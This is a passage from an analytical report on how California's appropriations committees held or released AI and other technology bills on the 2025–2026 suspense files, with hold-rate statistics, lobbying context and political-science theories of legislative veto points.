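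| Also self-driving cars and driver assistance | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| All bills on the two files | 859 | 229 | 27% |

The strictest rule gives the highest hold rate mainly because it leaves out five chatbot bills, all of which the committees released. Adding the borderline bills in the fourth and fifth rows lowers the rate because they all survived too.

Twenty-two cases are too few to prove much, since one more dead AI bill would have raised the rate to 32 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 13 to 48 percent. The committees could be holding AI bills half as often as other bills or nearly twice as often, and we couldn't tell from a single hearing. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the 22 outcomes are independent, when the same few people decided them together. The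 count does rule out the idea that the suspense file stops most AI bills that reach it.

The Assembly committee held four of its 12 AI measures (33 percent) and the Senate committee held two of its 10 (20 percent). These numbers are too small to show that the Assembly committee was tougher on AI. If it had held one fewer measure and the Senate committee one more, the rates would have been 25 and 30 percent.

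### The six measures that died

| Measure | Author | Subject | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | McNerney | Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure | Assembly committee |
| SB 1106 | Cabaldon | Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence | Assembly committee |
| SB 1146 | Gonzalez | Health-related digital replicas | Assembly committee |
| SCR 82 | Niello | A workgroup on the use of AI | Assembly committee |
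| AB 412 | Bauer-Kahan | Copyrighted material in the data used to train generative AI | Senate committee |
| AB 2545 | Schiavo | A report on how AI affects the labor force | Senate committee |

The lists don't include reasons, costs or opponents. The thresholds for the file imply that AB 412 and AB 2545 each had an estimated cost of at least $50,000 in at least one year, and that SB 1106 and SB 1146 probably each had one of at least $150,000. SCR 82 may have cost almost nothing, because workgroup proposals go on the Assembly's file regardless of cost.

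Two of the six had already passed through one suspense file that year. In May, the Senate Appropriations Committee released SB 1146 without amendments, and the Assembly committee did the same for AB 2545. The other chamber's committee then held each bill. SB 1106 was unusual because it was not on the Senate's suspense list in May, even though the Senate's threshold for General Fund costs is lower than the Assembly's. Either the bill or its cost estimate changed after that.

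Disagreement within the committee does not explain the holds very well. The Senate committee released eight AI bills, four of them on 5–2 votes: two on AI in health care, one on customer service chatbots and one on AI auditors. The three that passed unanimously dealt with public institutions: AI purchasing standards and training at public colleges, a community college pilot program, and notice to public employees when AI performs their work. Held bills get no vote, so nobody can tell whether the six that died were more divisive than the four that passed 5–2.

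The Assembly committee may have held SCR 82 because its author, Roger Niello, is a Republican. It held four of the six Niello measures on its file that day. SB 1146 may have overlapped with SB 1111, a broader bill on digital replicas that the committee released. Both explanations are guesses.

### Asking only for a study is not safer

Two of the six held measures, AB 2545 and SCR 82, asked the state to study AI and did not regulate anyone. The May results suggest that these holds are not surprising, even though advocates sometimes treat a study as the modest fallback when a regulation looks too ambitious.

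The May 14 list from the Assembly Appropriations Committee (2026) has 20 bills whose labels mention a study, report, task force or working group. The committee held 12 of them, or 60 percent, compared with 27 percent of all its bills. Of the eight it released, the Senate committee held five in August and released only one, a bill on protecting homes from wildfire from which the Assembly committee had already removed some requirements. The other two were not on the August file. In August, the Assembly committee held six of the seven Senate measures with such labels.

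This pattern is much stronger than anything in the AI count. A looser definition that also includes labels such as "Annual Progress Reports" still gives a May hold rate of about half. The Assembly's rule for study bills explains why so many are on the file, but not why the committee holds so many. One likely reason is that a study is easy to give up in a tight year, because it costs money right away and few people outside the capitol will notice if it doesn't happen.

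A third AI study bill, AB 2653, died in May. It called for a report on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many AI products run. All three AI measures on the 2026 files that called only for a report or a workgroup failed. Excluding the two that died in August, the committees held four of 20 AI measures that day, or 20 percent.

By contrast, all five chatbot bills were released in August. Five is too few to show that chatbot bills get special treatment, because at the general hold rate, all five would be released about one time in five. The appeal of protecting children may have helped them, and Buffy Wicks, who chairs the Assembly committee, wrote one of the five.

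### The May 2026 hearing

The Assembly committee had 11 AI bills on its May file by the same rule, if foundation models count as AI. It held three, which is again 27 percent:

- AB 1898, on workplace AI notices
- AB 2583, on AI training
- AB 2653, the foundation models report

It released the other eight without amendments.

However, the labels of AI bills don't always mention AI. AB 2656 is labeled "Notice to Public Employees" in May, and only its August label mentions AI. Adding it makes three holds out of 12, or 25 percent. Other AI bills with labels like this may have died in May, before they could get a second one.

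The Senate committee released at least seven AI bills on the same day, including SB 1146 and SB 1011, McNerney's second bill on AI in infrastructure. Those seven can be identified as AI bills because later labels or news coverage give their subjects. Identifying bills this way misses many that were held, so it can't produce a hold rate.

Following the 12 Assembly AI bills into August gives a better idea of what an AI bill faces over a whole year. The Assembly committee held three in May and the Senate committee held AB 2545 in August, so eight, or 67 percent, were held by neither committee. Seven of those came off both files. The eighth, AB 1988, which would have covered how companion chatbots respond to a crisis, never appeared on the Senate's August file. Of the Senate bills that started on the May file, 56 percent were held by neither committee. The AI bills did slightly better, but with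 only 12 of them, the gap is little more than one bill.

### 2025: most AI bills stopped earlier

*California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also covers AI bills that never reached the suspense file. MultiState counted 47 AI-related bills introduced in California that year, compared with 81 in Texas and 143 in New York. Just after the suspense hearings of August 29, only 17 could still reach Governor Newsom before the session's break.

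The other 30 bills, or 64 percent, had stopped. MultiState attributes only "several" of these to the August suspense file. Even if "several" meant ten, two-thirds would have stopped earlier, whether in a policy committee, without a hearing, or on the May suspense file.

AI bills survived at close to the normal rate in 2025. At most 17 of the 47 AI bills, or 36 percent, could have reached the governor, and the number of bills of all kinds that did so equaled 38 percent of those introduced. At that rate, 18 of the AI bills would have reached the governor. MultiState decides which bills count as AI-related, so a difference of one bill is not meaningful.

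Not all 30 were dead, either. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* reported that legislators postponed two AI bills to the following year, AB 1405 (which would make AI auditors register with the state) and SB 833. AB 412, also from 2025, was still pending a year later. Of these three, only AB 1405 got off the file in 2026.

LAist counted more than 30 technology and AI bills among those the committees decided on August 29, or about one in 20. The Senate committee's file had 425 bills and, according to a CalMatters transcript, the Assembly committee's had 261. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 29, 2025* (2025) includes three AI bills that passed 7–0. AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI itself when someone sues over harm, AB 489 covers AI and deceptive terms in health care, and AB 621 covers deepfake pornography.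 The committee held AB 410, on disclosure by bots, which is a counterexample to the chatbot bills' perfect record in 2026.

### Privacy, data centers and pricing

Other technology bills did at least as well as AI bills in August 2026. The groups in this table do not overlap:

| Subject | Measures | Held |
|---|---|---|
| AI (main count) | 22 | 6 |
| Privacy and personal data | 10 | 2 |
| Data centers | 6 | 0 |
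| Children's use of online services | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 8 (20%) |

The committees held eight of the 41 bills. At the general rate, they would have held about 11, but chance could easily account for the difference. Counting one more borderline case, a held bill labeled "Publicly Available Information", would bring the total to nine.

The two privacy bills that died both concerned people's movements or driving. AB 311 was the Consumer Driving Data Protection Act, and AB 322 covered precise location data. The bills that survived dealt with subjects such as data brokers, students' personal information and privacy in insurance. Bills on location data may face stronger commercial opposition, but the committee also released a bill on license plate readers, which track cars.

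The official results for 2025 seem to list some two-year bills as "held". The Senate Appropriations Committee recorded AB 322 as held in August 2025, but the bill was back on the file in 2026, when the committee held it again. AB 690, on paying lawyers for poor defendants, was also listed as held in 2025, and the committee released it a year later.

Data center bills fared better in 2026 than in 2025. In August 2025 the Senate committee held AB 222, which would have made data centers disclose how much energy they use. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told LAist that without it regulators could not accurately forecast demand. In 2026 both committees released her AB 1577, on data center reporting. All six data center bills on the August 2026 files survived, although the four in the Senate committee each drew two "no" votes. The better budget may have helped, as may growing public concern about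 electricity prices, but the lists aren't enough to separate those causes.

Bills on algorithmic pricing, in which software sets what customers pay, did worst in 2025. LAist reported that legislators killed bills to stop software from setting apartment rents and the prices of other goods and services. They released a bill against the use of pricing algorithms in contracts. They also released AB 446, on surveillance pricing (using people's personal information to decide what to charge them), after narrowing it to grocery stores. In May 2026 the Assembly Appropriations Committee released another surveillance pricing bill, AB 2564, without amendments, but it was not on the Senate's August file.

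### How many survivors came through intact?

The committees amended five of the 16 AI measures they released in August 2026. The Assembly committee amended three of the eight AI bills it released, or 38 percent, compared with 119 of all 213 bills it released, or 56 percent. AI bills were therefore less likely than others to be amended on suspense day.

The Assembly committee describes its amendments, and the three to AI bills look minor. It clarified the word "toy" in SB 867, a chatbot bill, and removed a reference to another bill from SB 1050, on synthetic performers. It took contingency language out of SB 813, on AI standards, but also sent that bill back to the Rules Committee, so SB 813 only loosely counts as a survivor. The other two, AB 1609 and AB 2575, are marked only "as amended" in the Senate list, so readers have to compare the texts to find out what was lost.

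The amendments of August 2025 were more serious. Besides AB 446, LAist describes two bills that survived in a much weaker form:

- One of three bills on AI in the workplace lost its appeals process for workers who think that AI made a mistake.
- A bill requiring warning labels on social media came out with smaller labels, a later start date and no right for private citizens to sue over violations.

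Counting all three surviving bills as successes would overstate what they achieved. AB 446 no longer covered most of the businesses it was written for, and the workplace bill kept a rule about AI decisions but gave workers no way to challenge a wrong one. Removing the right to sue also weakens a bill, because it leaves enforcement to public officials who may have other priorities.

Cutting a provision from a bill isn't always a defeat, though. In May 2026 Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove water data reporting from AB 1577. At the same hearing the committee released AB 2469, a separate bill on data centers' water use, so the cut may have avoided duplication.

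Of the 22 AI measures on the suspense file in August 2026, 73 percent survived, but only 11 (50 percent) survived without amendment. Even the 50 percent figure overstates success in one respect, because it excludes cuts made before suspense day, such as the loss of SB 833's incident-reporting system.

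## Who decides which bills are held?

The chairs of the two appropriations committees have the most say over which bills die on the suspense file, but they don't decide alone. Legislative leaders appoint them, the governor's administration supplies many of the cost estimates, and colleagues ask them for favors. Lobbyists try to influence all of these people. The results from August 2026 give little support to the claim that industry uses the suspense file to kill AI bills, although business groups may have more success at earlier stages and in getting bills amended.

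### The chairs

Micheli, the Sacramento lobbyist, told CalMatters that the chair is "most influential" in deciding which bills stay or go. The chair has this power partly because holding a bill takes no vote. If the chair leaves a bill out, it dies unless other members object in public.

Appropriations chairs also take the blame for decisions that other people wanted. Lorena Gonzalez, the former Assembly Appropriations chair, said policy committee chairs would admit they had been unable to kill certain bills and then say, "here are the bills I think you should kill." She said these requests made her angry. Because of such requests, a policy committee's vote for a bill is weaker evidence of support than it looks. SB 833, the bill on AI in critical infrastructure, passed its policy committees unanimously, but some of those votes could have come from members who were happy for Appropriations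 to stop it later.

Private requests like these weaken Gonzalez's own argument that the process isn't secretive, since anyone can read the committee's analyses. A bill's author could read every public document and still not know that a colleague had voted for the bill and then asked the Appropriations chair to hold it.

Mike Gatto, who also chaired the Assembly committee, told CalMatters that one fellow Democrat targeted him during a reelection campaign because he had killed the member's bill. Another retaliated by killing one of Gatto's bills in a different committee. Both evidently thought Gatto had made the decision.

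### Trading favors

The second story shows how committee chairs can trade favors or punish each other, because a member who chairs one committee also writes bills that have to get through others.

The two appropriations chairs especially depend on each other, because each one's costlier bills must get off the other's file. On August 13, 2026, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, chaired by Buffy Wicks, released all eight bills by Sabrina Cervantes, and the Senate Appropriations Committee, chaired by Cervantes, released all eight bills by Wicks. If each bill had a 25 percent chance of being held, all 16 would be released only about one time in 100.

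This doesn't prove that they made a deal. Appropriations chairs know what makes a bill expensive, so they may write cheaper bills or drop the weak ones early. The committees also amended nine of the 16 bills.

The Assembly committee's results also include first-person requests, apparently from the chair's script, to be added as an author or co-author of six bills. The committee released all six, including SB 1119, on companion chatbots.

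### The leaders who appoint the chairs

Senate leader Monique Limón appointed Senator Sabrina Cervantes to chair the committee in December 2025, according to Cervantes's press release (2025). Anna Caballero had chaired it under the previous leader, Mike McGuire. Caballero moved to the Agriculture Committee, according to Westside Connect's *Senator Anna M. Caballero Named Chair of the Senate Committee on Agriculture*. In the Assembly, the Speaker appoints the chairs. A chair who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to follow the leader's wishes, even without instructions on particular bills.

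Leaders' influence is hard to observe directly. Gatto and Gonzalez described pressure from colleagues to CalMatters, not orders from a speaker. But the hold rates suggest the choice of chair has little effect on how many bills a committee holds. The Senate committee held 29 percent of its bills in May 2025, under Caballero, and 27 percent in May 2026, under Cervantes. The Assembly committee's rate fell further, from 35 to 27 percent, although Wicks was chair both times. The chair may have more effect on which bills the committee holds.

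The rates for 2026 are also oddly similar. Each committee held between 26.5 and 27.3 percent of its bills in both May and August. If the four results were independent, they would be this close by chance less than one time in 100. Leaders may have given both chairs a target, but nobody has reported one, and patterns like this are easy to find by accident when looking through a table of results.

### Committee staff and the governor's administration

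Committee staff write the fiscal analyses, and they are among the first people lobbyists contact. CSAC, the counties' association, said it spoke with committee staff and members before the August 2026 hearings and sent letters about how bills would affect local governments.

A few staff members may handle most AI bills. Each entry in the Assembly committee's August results has a pair of initials beside it, probably those of the responsible analyst. The same initials appear beside nine of the 12 AI measures, including three of the four that the committee held. They also appear beside many bills on courts, crime and privacy, so the assignments seem to follow subject areas. If the initials are analysts', one person's understanding of AI could affect most of the AI analyses in that house.

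The Department of Finance, the governor's budget office, has no vote, but it can make a bill look unaffordable. An unfavorable estimate doesn't always stop a bill. In 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce publicized a Finance estimate that AB 1776, a bill to strengthen the state's antitrust law, would worsen the deficit. The Senate committee released the bill anyway, and Governor Newsom signed it.

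CalMatters says the governor's policy team is also among the few groups that know exactly why most held bills died. The team's influence comes largely from the governor's veto. Newsom vetoed nearly 16 percent of the bills that reached him in 2024. CalMatters (2025) reported that he usually cites cost, redundancy or bad policy, but also blocks bills because they are controversial or powerful interests oppose them. If the governor's staff tell a chair privately that a veto is coming, the chair can hold the bill and spare the governor a public decision.

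Newsom does not seem to have been spared many decisions about labor's AI bills in 2026. Nine AI bills from the unions' slate reached his desk that year, and he publicly vetoed two of them. He had vetoed SB 7, a bill on AI and firing, in 2025, and in February 2026 union leaders warned that his record on AI would affect their support for any presidential campaign.

### What business got in August 2026

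The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) publishes a list of "cost driver" bills that it says would raise costs for businesses and consumers. According to its *Affordability Agenda Recap Following Key Fiscal Hurdle* (2026), only six of the year's 31 listed bills reached the August suspense hearings.

| Bill | Subject | Result on August 13 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1075 | Permits and community air pollution | Held |
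| SB 947 | Automated decision systems at work | Released |
| AB 2646 | Minimum pay for farm workers | Released |
| SB 951 | Notice of layoffs caused by technology | Released with amendments |
| AB 2575 | AI in health care | Released with amendments |
| AB 1776 | Antitrust | Released with amendments |

The committees held one of the six bills that faced business opposition (17 percent), compared with 27 percent of all bills. At the overall rate, they would hold one or none of six bills about half the time, so business opposition had no visible effect on whether these bills survived. CalChamber credited its opposition only "in part" for the hold on SB 1075.

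Business did win a change to AB 1776. Lawmakers removed the private right of action before the vote, so private parties could not sue under the new provisions. KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* described the bill as watered down and reported a widespread campaign against it by business groups. That campaign is a likely reason for the change, though CalChamber still opposed the amended bill.

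CalChamber's stronger claim is about the other 25 bills, which had apparently stopped before August. It attributes most of these failures to months of advocacy and growing concern about the cost of living. At the 2023–24 death rate of 52 percent, about 16 of the 31 bills would have died in the legislature by the end of the session, well below the 25 that had apparently stopped before the August hearings.

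The comparison probably overstates CalChamber's influence, because CalChamber picked bills that it expected to be expensive or disruptive, and such bills might die more often even if nobody lobbied against them. A fairer comparison would use bills of similar cost and ambition that CalChamber did not oppose. Still, if business opposition does kill bills, it seems to do so mostly before the last suspense hearing.

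### What labor got

Gonzalez, who used to run the Assembly's suspense file, is now president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, one of the main sponsors of AI bills. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the unions' nine AI bills. The nine included bills sponsored by the federation, the Teamsters, nurses, communications workers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

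At least seven union-backed AI bills that reached the governor had been on the August suspense files:

- SB 903, SB 947 and AB 1979 came off without amendments.
- SB 951, AB 1609, AB 1883 and AB 2575 came off with amendments.

This record is perfect because the nine-bill slate includes only bills that reached the governor, which a bill held in committee could not have done. The slate therefore doesn't show how often the committees hold labor's bills. In Piedmont Exedra's *'Be on the right side of history'* (2026), Gonzalez said in February that the federation would sponsor or support two dozen bills on AI and workers. If all nine came from those two dozen, about 15 failed to reach the governor. The two groups of bills may not match exactly, and the missing ones could have stopped at any stage.

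Labor also lost at the suspense file. In August the Senate committee held AB 1564, the bill on confidential union conversations.

The best comparison between business and labor comes from three AI bills that CalChamber opposed and unions supported: SB 947, SB 951 and AB 2575. Labor won all three contests at the suspense stage, where the committees released the bills, two with amendments. Newsom then signed SB 947 and SB 951 but vetoed AB 2575, which was the only business victory.

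### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying totals can't show how much a company spent on a particular bill. Companies that lobby in Sacramento report their spending every quarter and list the bills they worked on, but they don't have to break down the total by bill.

Estimates of lobbying spending on particular bills usually come from one side. Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group critical of the industry, estimated that technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in the first six months of the session lobbying against bills on children and chatbots, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, said opponents of labor's 2026 AI bills had spent "millions of dollars" to defeat them, but her statement, published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), gave no breakdown.

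Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political network that favors lighter AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the same year, Meta put $20 million into a committee for California elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

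These sums could affect a suspense decision even if nobody mentioned them to the chair. A legislator who has seen an industry committee spend heavily against a colleague may be less willing to fight for an AI bill, and lobbying reports would not record this reluctance.

### Research on influence in committees

Studies of lobbying generally find that money is a poor predictor of who wins and that opponents of change start with a large advantage. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. The issues came from asking a sample of lobbyists what they were working on, which avoided choosing only famous fights. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues. The side with more money won only about half the time.

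Part of the explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, many of which well-funded groups won. Groups that benefit from that policy often need only raise doubts about a new proposal to stop it. Opponents of AI bills in Sacramento have the same advantage. But many proposals fail without much resistance, which makes it harder to attribute a particular bill's failure to its opponents.

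Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, studied whether money affects the work legislators do before a vote. They took one bill from each of three US House committees, on dairy policy, job training and natural gas, and measured how actively each member took part. Contributions made members more active if they already agreed with the donor. Money given to likely opponents had little effect or made them less active.

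That kind of influence would fit the suspense file. A donor who wants a bill held doesn't need to change anyone's vote, because the bill may never get a vote. It is enough for the bill's supporters on the committee to put their effort into something else, or for its critics to talk to the chair more often. A study of roll calls would miss this influence.

*When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies 2018) compares donations to the same state legislators before and after they gained or lost positions such as a committee chair. Interest groups gave more while the legislators held these positions. Donors therefore seem to think that chairs are worth knowing, though the donations don't show that donors got what they wanted. Business groups also pay attention to the appointments. The San Diego Regional Chamber's *New State Senate Committee Assignments*, for example, describes chairs as "key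 gatekeepers" who can advance or halt legislation. The change of Senate chair from Caballero to Cervantes in December 2025 offers a local test. If technology companies value the position, their donations to Cervantes should have risen soon afterward, and those to Caballero should have fallen.

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that business is most powerful when few voters are paying attention. His main evidence is that corporate managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the rules they wanted on hostile takeovers. They had a harder time on executive pay, which attracted more public anger.

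The AI results from August 2026 are consistent with this. The committees released all five chatbot bills and the prominent bills on AI at work, and the six measures they held included obscure ones on agentic AI and a state workgroup. But a committee that wanted to avoid bad publicity would have made similar choices without any pressure from business.

### Does industry kill AI bills on the suspense file?

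Industry opposition is one of several plausible explanations for a hold. The state may also be unable to afford the bill, the bill may be badly written, or its author may have wanted publicity and never expected it to pass.

Industry opposition probably isn't the main reason that AI bills are held on the file. The committees released all three AI bills on CalChamber's list, but they held two measures that only asked the state to study AI. Studies impose few duties on companies, so industry has less reason to fight them. Industry opposition is a more plausible explanation for SB 833, since five business groups had opposed at least one version of it.

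Money was a constraint in 2026. Early in the year, the state faced a projected deficit of $18 billion, according to Local News Matters. Newsom's budget plan was balanced by May but left little to spare. Sisney (2026), in *August 2026 budget bills starting to emerge*, reports that the June budget set aside around $1 billion from the General Fund for end-of-session priorities. Divided among the roughly 625 bills the two committees released in August, that would have been about $1.6 million each. The two known cost estimates for SB 833 total $6.4 million in its first year.

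But a committee can release an expensive bill without committing the state to pay for it. On August 13, the Assembly committee made SB 944, on acupuncture coverage, contingent on the legislature providing money. It did the same with a new redistricting commission in SB 1414, and could have done so with SB 833. A high cost therefore puts a bill at risk but doesn't fully explain why the committee chose to hold it.

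Weak drafting is also a doubtful explanation for why a bill is held, because the committees regularly repair bills. In August the Assembly committee amended more than half of the bills it released, often to clarify definitions or correct technical errors. Drafting is a more convincing reason when a bill needs more work than the remaining time allows, or when the author refuses to fix a problem that the analysis warned about.

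Some legislators probably want only the publicity of announcing a bill, but several whose AI and technology bills were held kept trying. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 while SB 833 was still waiting, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan followed her failed 2025 data center bill with AB 1577. Legislators who want publicity can also reintroduce bills, so accepting difficult amendments to keep a bill alive is better evidence that a legislator wants it to pass. McNerney accepted such an amendment when he removed incident reporting from SB 833.

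A fifth explanation, duplication, may best explain why AB 2545, which called for a report on AI and the labor force, was held. The Senate committee held it the same day the Assembly committee released SB 951. As signed, SB 951 directs the state's employment agency to study AI's effect on hiring and the workforce. If SB 951 already included that requirement in August, AB 2545 was largely unnecessary.

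Better records could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industry opposition | More holds among opposed bills than among unopposed bills of similar cost | Dated opposition letters and records of meetings |
| Budget limits | More holds as costs rise, and fewer once an author finds funding | Cost estimates for each version |
| Weak drafting | Bills that pass later after substantial repairs | Warnings in analyses and later versions |
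| Publicity only | Authors who make little effort after the announcement | Refused amendments and missed deadlines |
| Duplication | Holds on bills that overlap with a surviving bill or existing law | Comparisons of the texts |

Even with these records, a simple comparison of opposed and unopposed bills could mislead. Groups may ignore bills that would fail anyway and concentrate on those likely to pass, which would make their opposition look less effective than it is. They may also target the most ambitious bills, which are at risk of failing for other reasons, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of their opposition.

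A bill that one committee releases and the other later holds is more informative if its text and cost barely changed in between. AB 2545 and SB 1146, on health-related digital replicas, are worth checking because each came off its first file without amendments. If a new opponent appeared between the two hearings and the cost stayed the same, the case for industry influence would be stronger. If a similar bill moved ahead in the meantime, duplication would be a more likely reason for the hold.

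AI bills are too few to settle the question statistically any time soon. If opposition raised the hold rate from 27 to 37 percent, detecting that difference reliably would take about 340 opposed bills and 340 unopposed ones. In 2026 the committees made only about 40 identifiable suspense decisions on AI bills, so a study limited to AI would need more than 15 years of data. A study of bills on every subject could collect enough in a year or two.

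## What does the veto-points literature predict?

Too few AI bills exist for counting alone to show who blocks them and why. Political scientists have studied how legislatures block bills for decades, and their work suggests that an AI oversight bill has the best chance of passing if it is narrow, costs the state little and goes only slightly beyond existing law. They agree less about who blocks bills. Some think individual committee chairs do and some think the majority party does, while others think neither can block a bill for long if a majority of members supports it.

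### Blocking without a vote

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that a group can also be powerful if customs and procedures keep issues that threaten it from coming up. Decisions that never happened are hard to study, though legislatures make this easier because a held bill at least leaves a text, an author and a date. But a California legislator who can introduce only 35 bills in a session may never introduce one that a chair is likely to hold, and a count of dead bills will miss it.

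*Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner, 2023) covers 1,019,956 bills from all 50 US states between 2011 and 2023. The median bill died without any vote.

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay argued in 1983 that whether a committee uses its power to hold a bill depends on what the full house can do with the bill afterward. If members can amend it freely, the committee has to compare existing law with the version the house will pass, and its own draft hardly matters. It may therefore hold a bill that it likes. If members can only accept or reject the bill, the committee can write the version it prefers and leave them to choose between that version and existing law.

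If Immergut's conclusion about doctors holds for other lobbies, a technology association with the same arguments and budget could block a bill in one state and fail in another because the second has fewer veto points.

Tsebelis made the idea more precise with the win set, the range of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo (the law if no bill passes). Adding a veto player can shrink the win set but can't enlarge it. The win set stays the same if the new player's views fall between those of the existing players, which Tsebelis calls the absorption rule. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart their views are.

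### A worked example

Suppose a single number measures how strictly the law regulates AI developers. Existing law is at 0. The Appropriations chair's ideal is 2, the governor's is 4 and the floor median's is 6. The floor median is the member with as many colleagues who want stricter rules as want looser ones, so a bill that this member prefers to existing law can win a majority. Each of the three accepts any bill that is closer to their ideal than existing law is.

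| Who | Ideal | Accepts anything between |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations chair | 2 | 0 and 4 |
| Governor | 4 | 0 and 8 |
| Floor median | 6 | 0 and 12 |

The win set, the range that all three accept, runs from 0 to 4. A bill at 6 is four steps from the chair's ideal, while existing law is only two steps away, so the chair holds the bill even though a majority would have voted for it and the governor would have signed it. A bill at 3.9 can pass because it is only 1.9 steps from the chair's ideal.

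The chair gains very little from a bill at 3.9, though, and takes a risk by releasing it. Once the bill is on the floor, the majority can amend it back up to 6, and the governor will still sign it, since 6 is closer to 4 than 0 is. The chair prefers existing law to that result. A chair who expects this will also hold back a bill at 3.9, even though all three prefer it to existing law.

The chair therefore has to trust members not to undo the deal with floor amendments. An author who will need the same chair next year has a reason to refuse such amendments, and a speaker may be able to promise that they won't come up. Timing also helps, because when a committee releases a bill in mid-August of an even-numbered year, the house has less than three weeks to undo the deal before the session ends.

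If the chair could rule out all amendments, the chair would offer a bill at 2. The majority wants 6, so it would accept 2 over 0. The same three people could thus produce a law at 2, a law at 3.9 or no law, depending on who writes the final text and whether the chair believes the others.

Some changes to the example matter much more than others:

- A second chair at 3 would accept anything up to 6, so the win set stays the same. This is the absorption rule at work. A second chair at 1 would cut the win set in half, to between 0 and 2.
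- A new governor at 10 changes nothing, because the first chair is still the obstacle. Supporters of AI regulation could win the governor's race and still get no stricter law.
- If the first chair moves from 2 to 3, the win set grows to 6. One step in the chair's views makes room for two more steps of regulation.

Real bills vary on more than one dimension. Two equally strict bills can differ in what they cost the state, who enforces them and which companies have to comply, and a chair may care more about any of these than about strictness.

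### Chairs, parties or individual members?

In *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design*, Howard and Provins (2026) sort the main theories by whether they locate power in committees, in control of the floor calendar, or in the median member.

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) leaves parties out. Members vote for whatever they prefer, and the result depends on a few decisive members. One is the floor median. Where a rule requires a supermajority, another is the member whose vote completes it, such as the 60th senator needed to end a filibuster in the US Senate or, in California, the member who completes the two-thirds vote to override a veto. Committees have little independent power in this model because a determined majority can take a bill away from them. The model therefore predicts that the bill at 6 passes.

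Krehbiel objected to party theories mainly because they implied that leaders would constantly have to press centrist members to vote against their own opinions. Cox and McCubbins answer that leaders can avoid this by choosing which bills come up for a vote. Even if every bill that reached the floor ended up exactly where the median member wanted it, a party that blocked all the bills moving policy in one direction would still have a large effect on the law.

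Suppose Democrats control the legislature and the median Democrat is at 7. Most Democrats then like the bill at 6, and the party has no reason to block it. But if existing law were already at 6.5, the floor median would want to relax it to 6, and the governor would agree. Most Democrats would not, so their leaders would keep the bill from coming to a vote.

| Who can block | New bill at 6 when the law is at 0 | Cut to 6 when the law is at 6.5 |
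|---|---|---|
| An independent chair at 2 | Held | Passes |
| The majority party, with its median at 7 | Passes | Held |
| Only the floor median and the governor | Passes | Passes |

Based on the table, one way to tell the theories apart is to look for a committee that holds a strict AI bill most Democrats want. Neither the simple form of party control nor Krehbiel's model can explain such a hold. Either the chair has real independence or someone else, such as the governor's staff, has asked for it.

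Cox and McCubbins allow for independent chairs. They argue that the less a party's members agree, the more its senior members want the power to block each other's proposals. If California's Democrats disagree about AI more than about most subjects, chairs should have more freedom to hold AI bills than other bills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a hold is then consistent with the theory whether or not most of the party wanted the bill.

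A third group of scholars thinks parties are more powerful when they agree internally and differ sharply from their opponents, because members then give their leaders more power. Consistent with this, *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* found that majority parties had more influence over lawmaking in polarized states and where the majority was cohesive. Shor and Kistner's results are mixed. As a legislature became more polarized, majority parties passed more of the bills they wanted, but more bills they opposed also passed.

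Cox and McCubbins think members let leaders control the agenda because a good party record helps them win elections. *Majority Party Disadvantage* used close elections to compare state parties that barely won a majority with those that barely missed it. Winning control brought little short-term electoral advantage, and the majority party did worse later. This seems to weaken the electoral explanation, though leaders could still control the agenda for other reasons, such as getting the policies they want.

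### Testing whether the rules matter

Most tests count majority-party rolls. A roll occurs when a bill passes even though most members of the majority party voted against it. If leaders are good at keeping unwelcome bills off the floor, rolls should be rare.

In a 2013 study, Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman compared roll rates in all 50 states in the 1999–2000 session. According to Shor and Kistner's summary, majorities were rolled less often where they chose committee members and where committees could block bills. Control of the floor calendar also lowered the rate. Jackman's dissertation, *The institutional foundations of majority party power*, includes the study and controls for other possible sources of party power. In later work, Jackman found that gatekeeping was weaker where the full house had to approve committee members or could pull a bill from committee by petition.

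These comparisons can't fully separate the effects of the rules from other differences between the states that adopted them. A state with a strong party tradition might have both strict gatekeeping rules and disciplined members. Evidence from Colorado is more convincing because the rules changed there while the members stayed the same.

Until 1988, some committee chairs in Colorado killed bills by never scheduling a hearing, by holding a hearing but no vote before the deadline, or by failing to deliver the committee's report on time, according to the Colorado Legislative Council's voter guide, *An Analysis of 1988 Ballot Proposals* (1988). In the House, a Rules Committee of seven majority and four minority members could also keep a bill off the floor calendar after another committee had approved it. Two-thirds of a committee's members could petition for a hearing, but this rarely worked because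 most of them belonged to the chair's party.

Wayne Knox, a Democratic legislator who spent most of a 32-year career in the minority, joined 23 groups in putting a constitutional amendment on the ballot. They called it GAVEL, for "Give A Vote to Every Legislator", and it won by 44 points, according to CPR News' *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?*. The amendment made three changes:

- Every bill gets a hearing and a committee vote.
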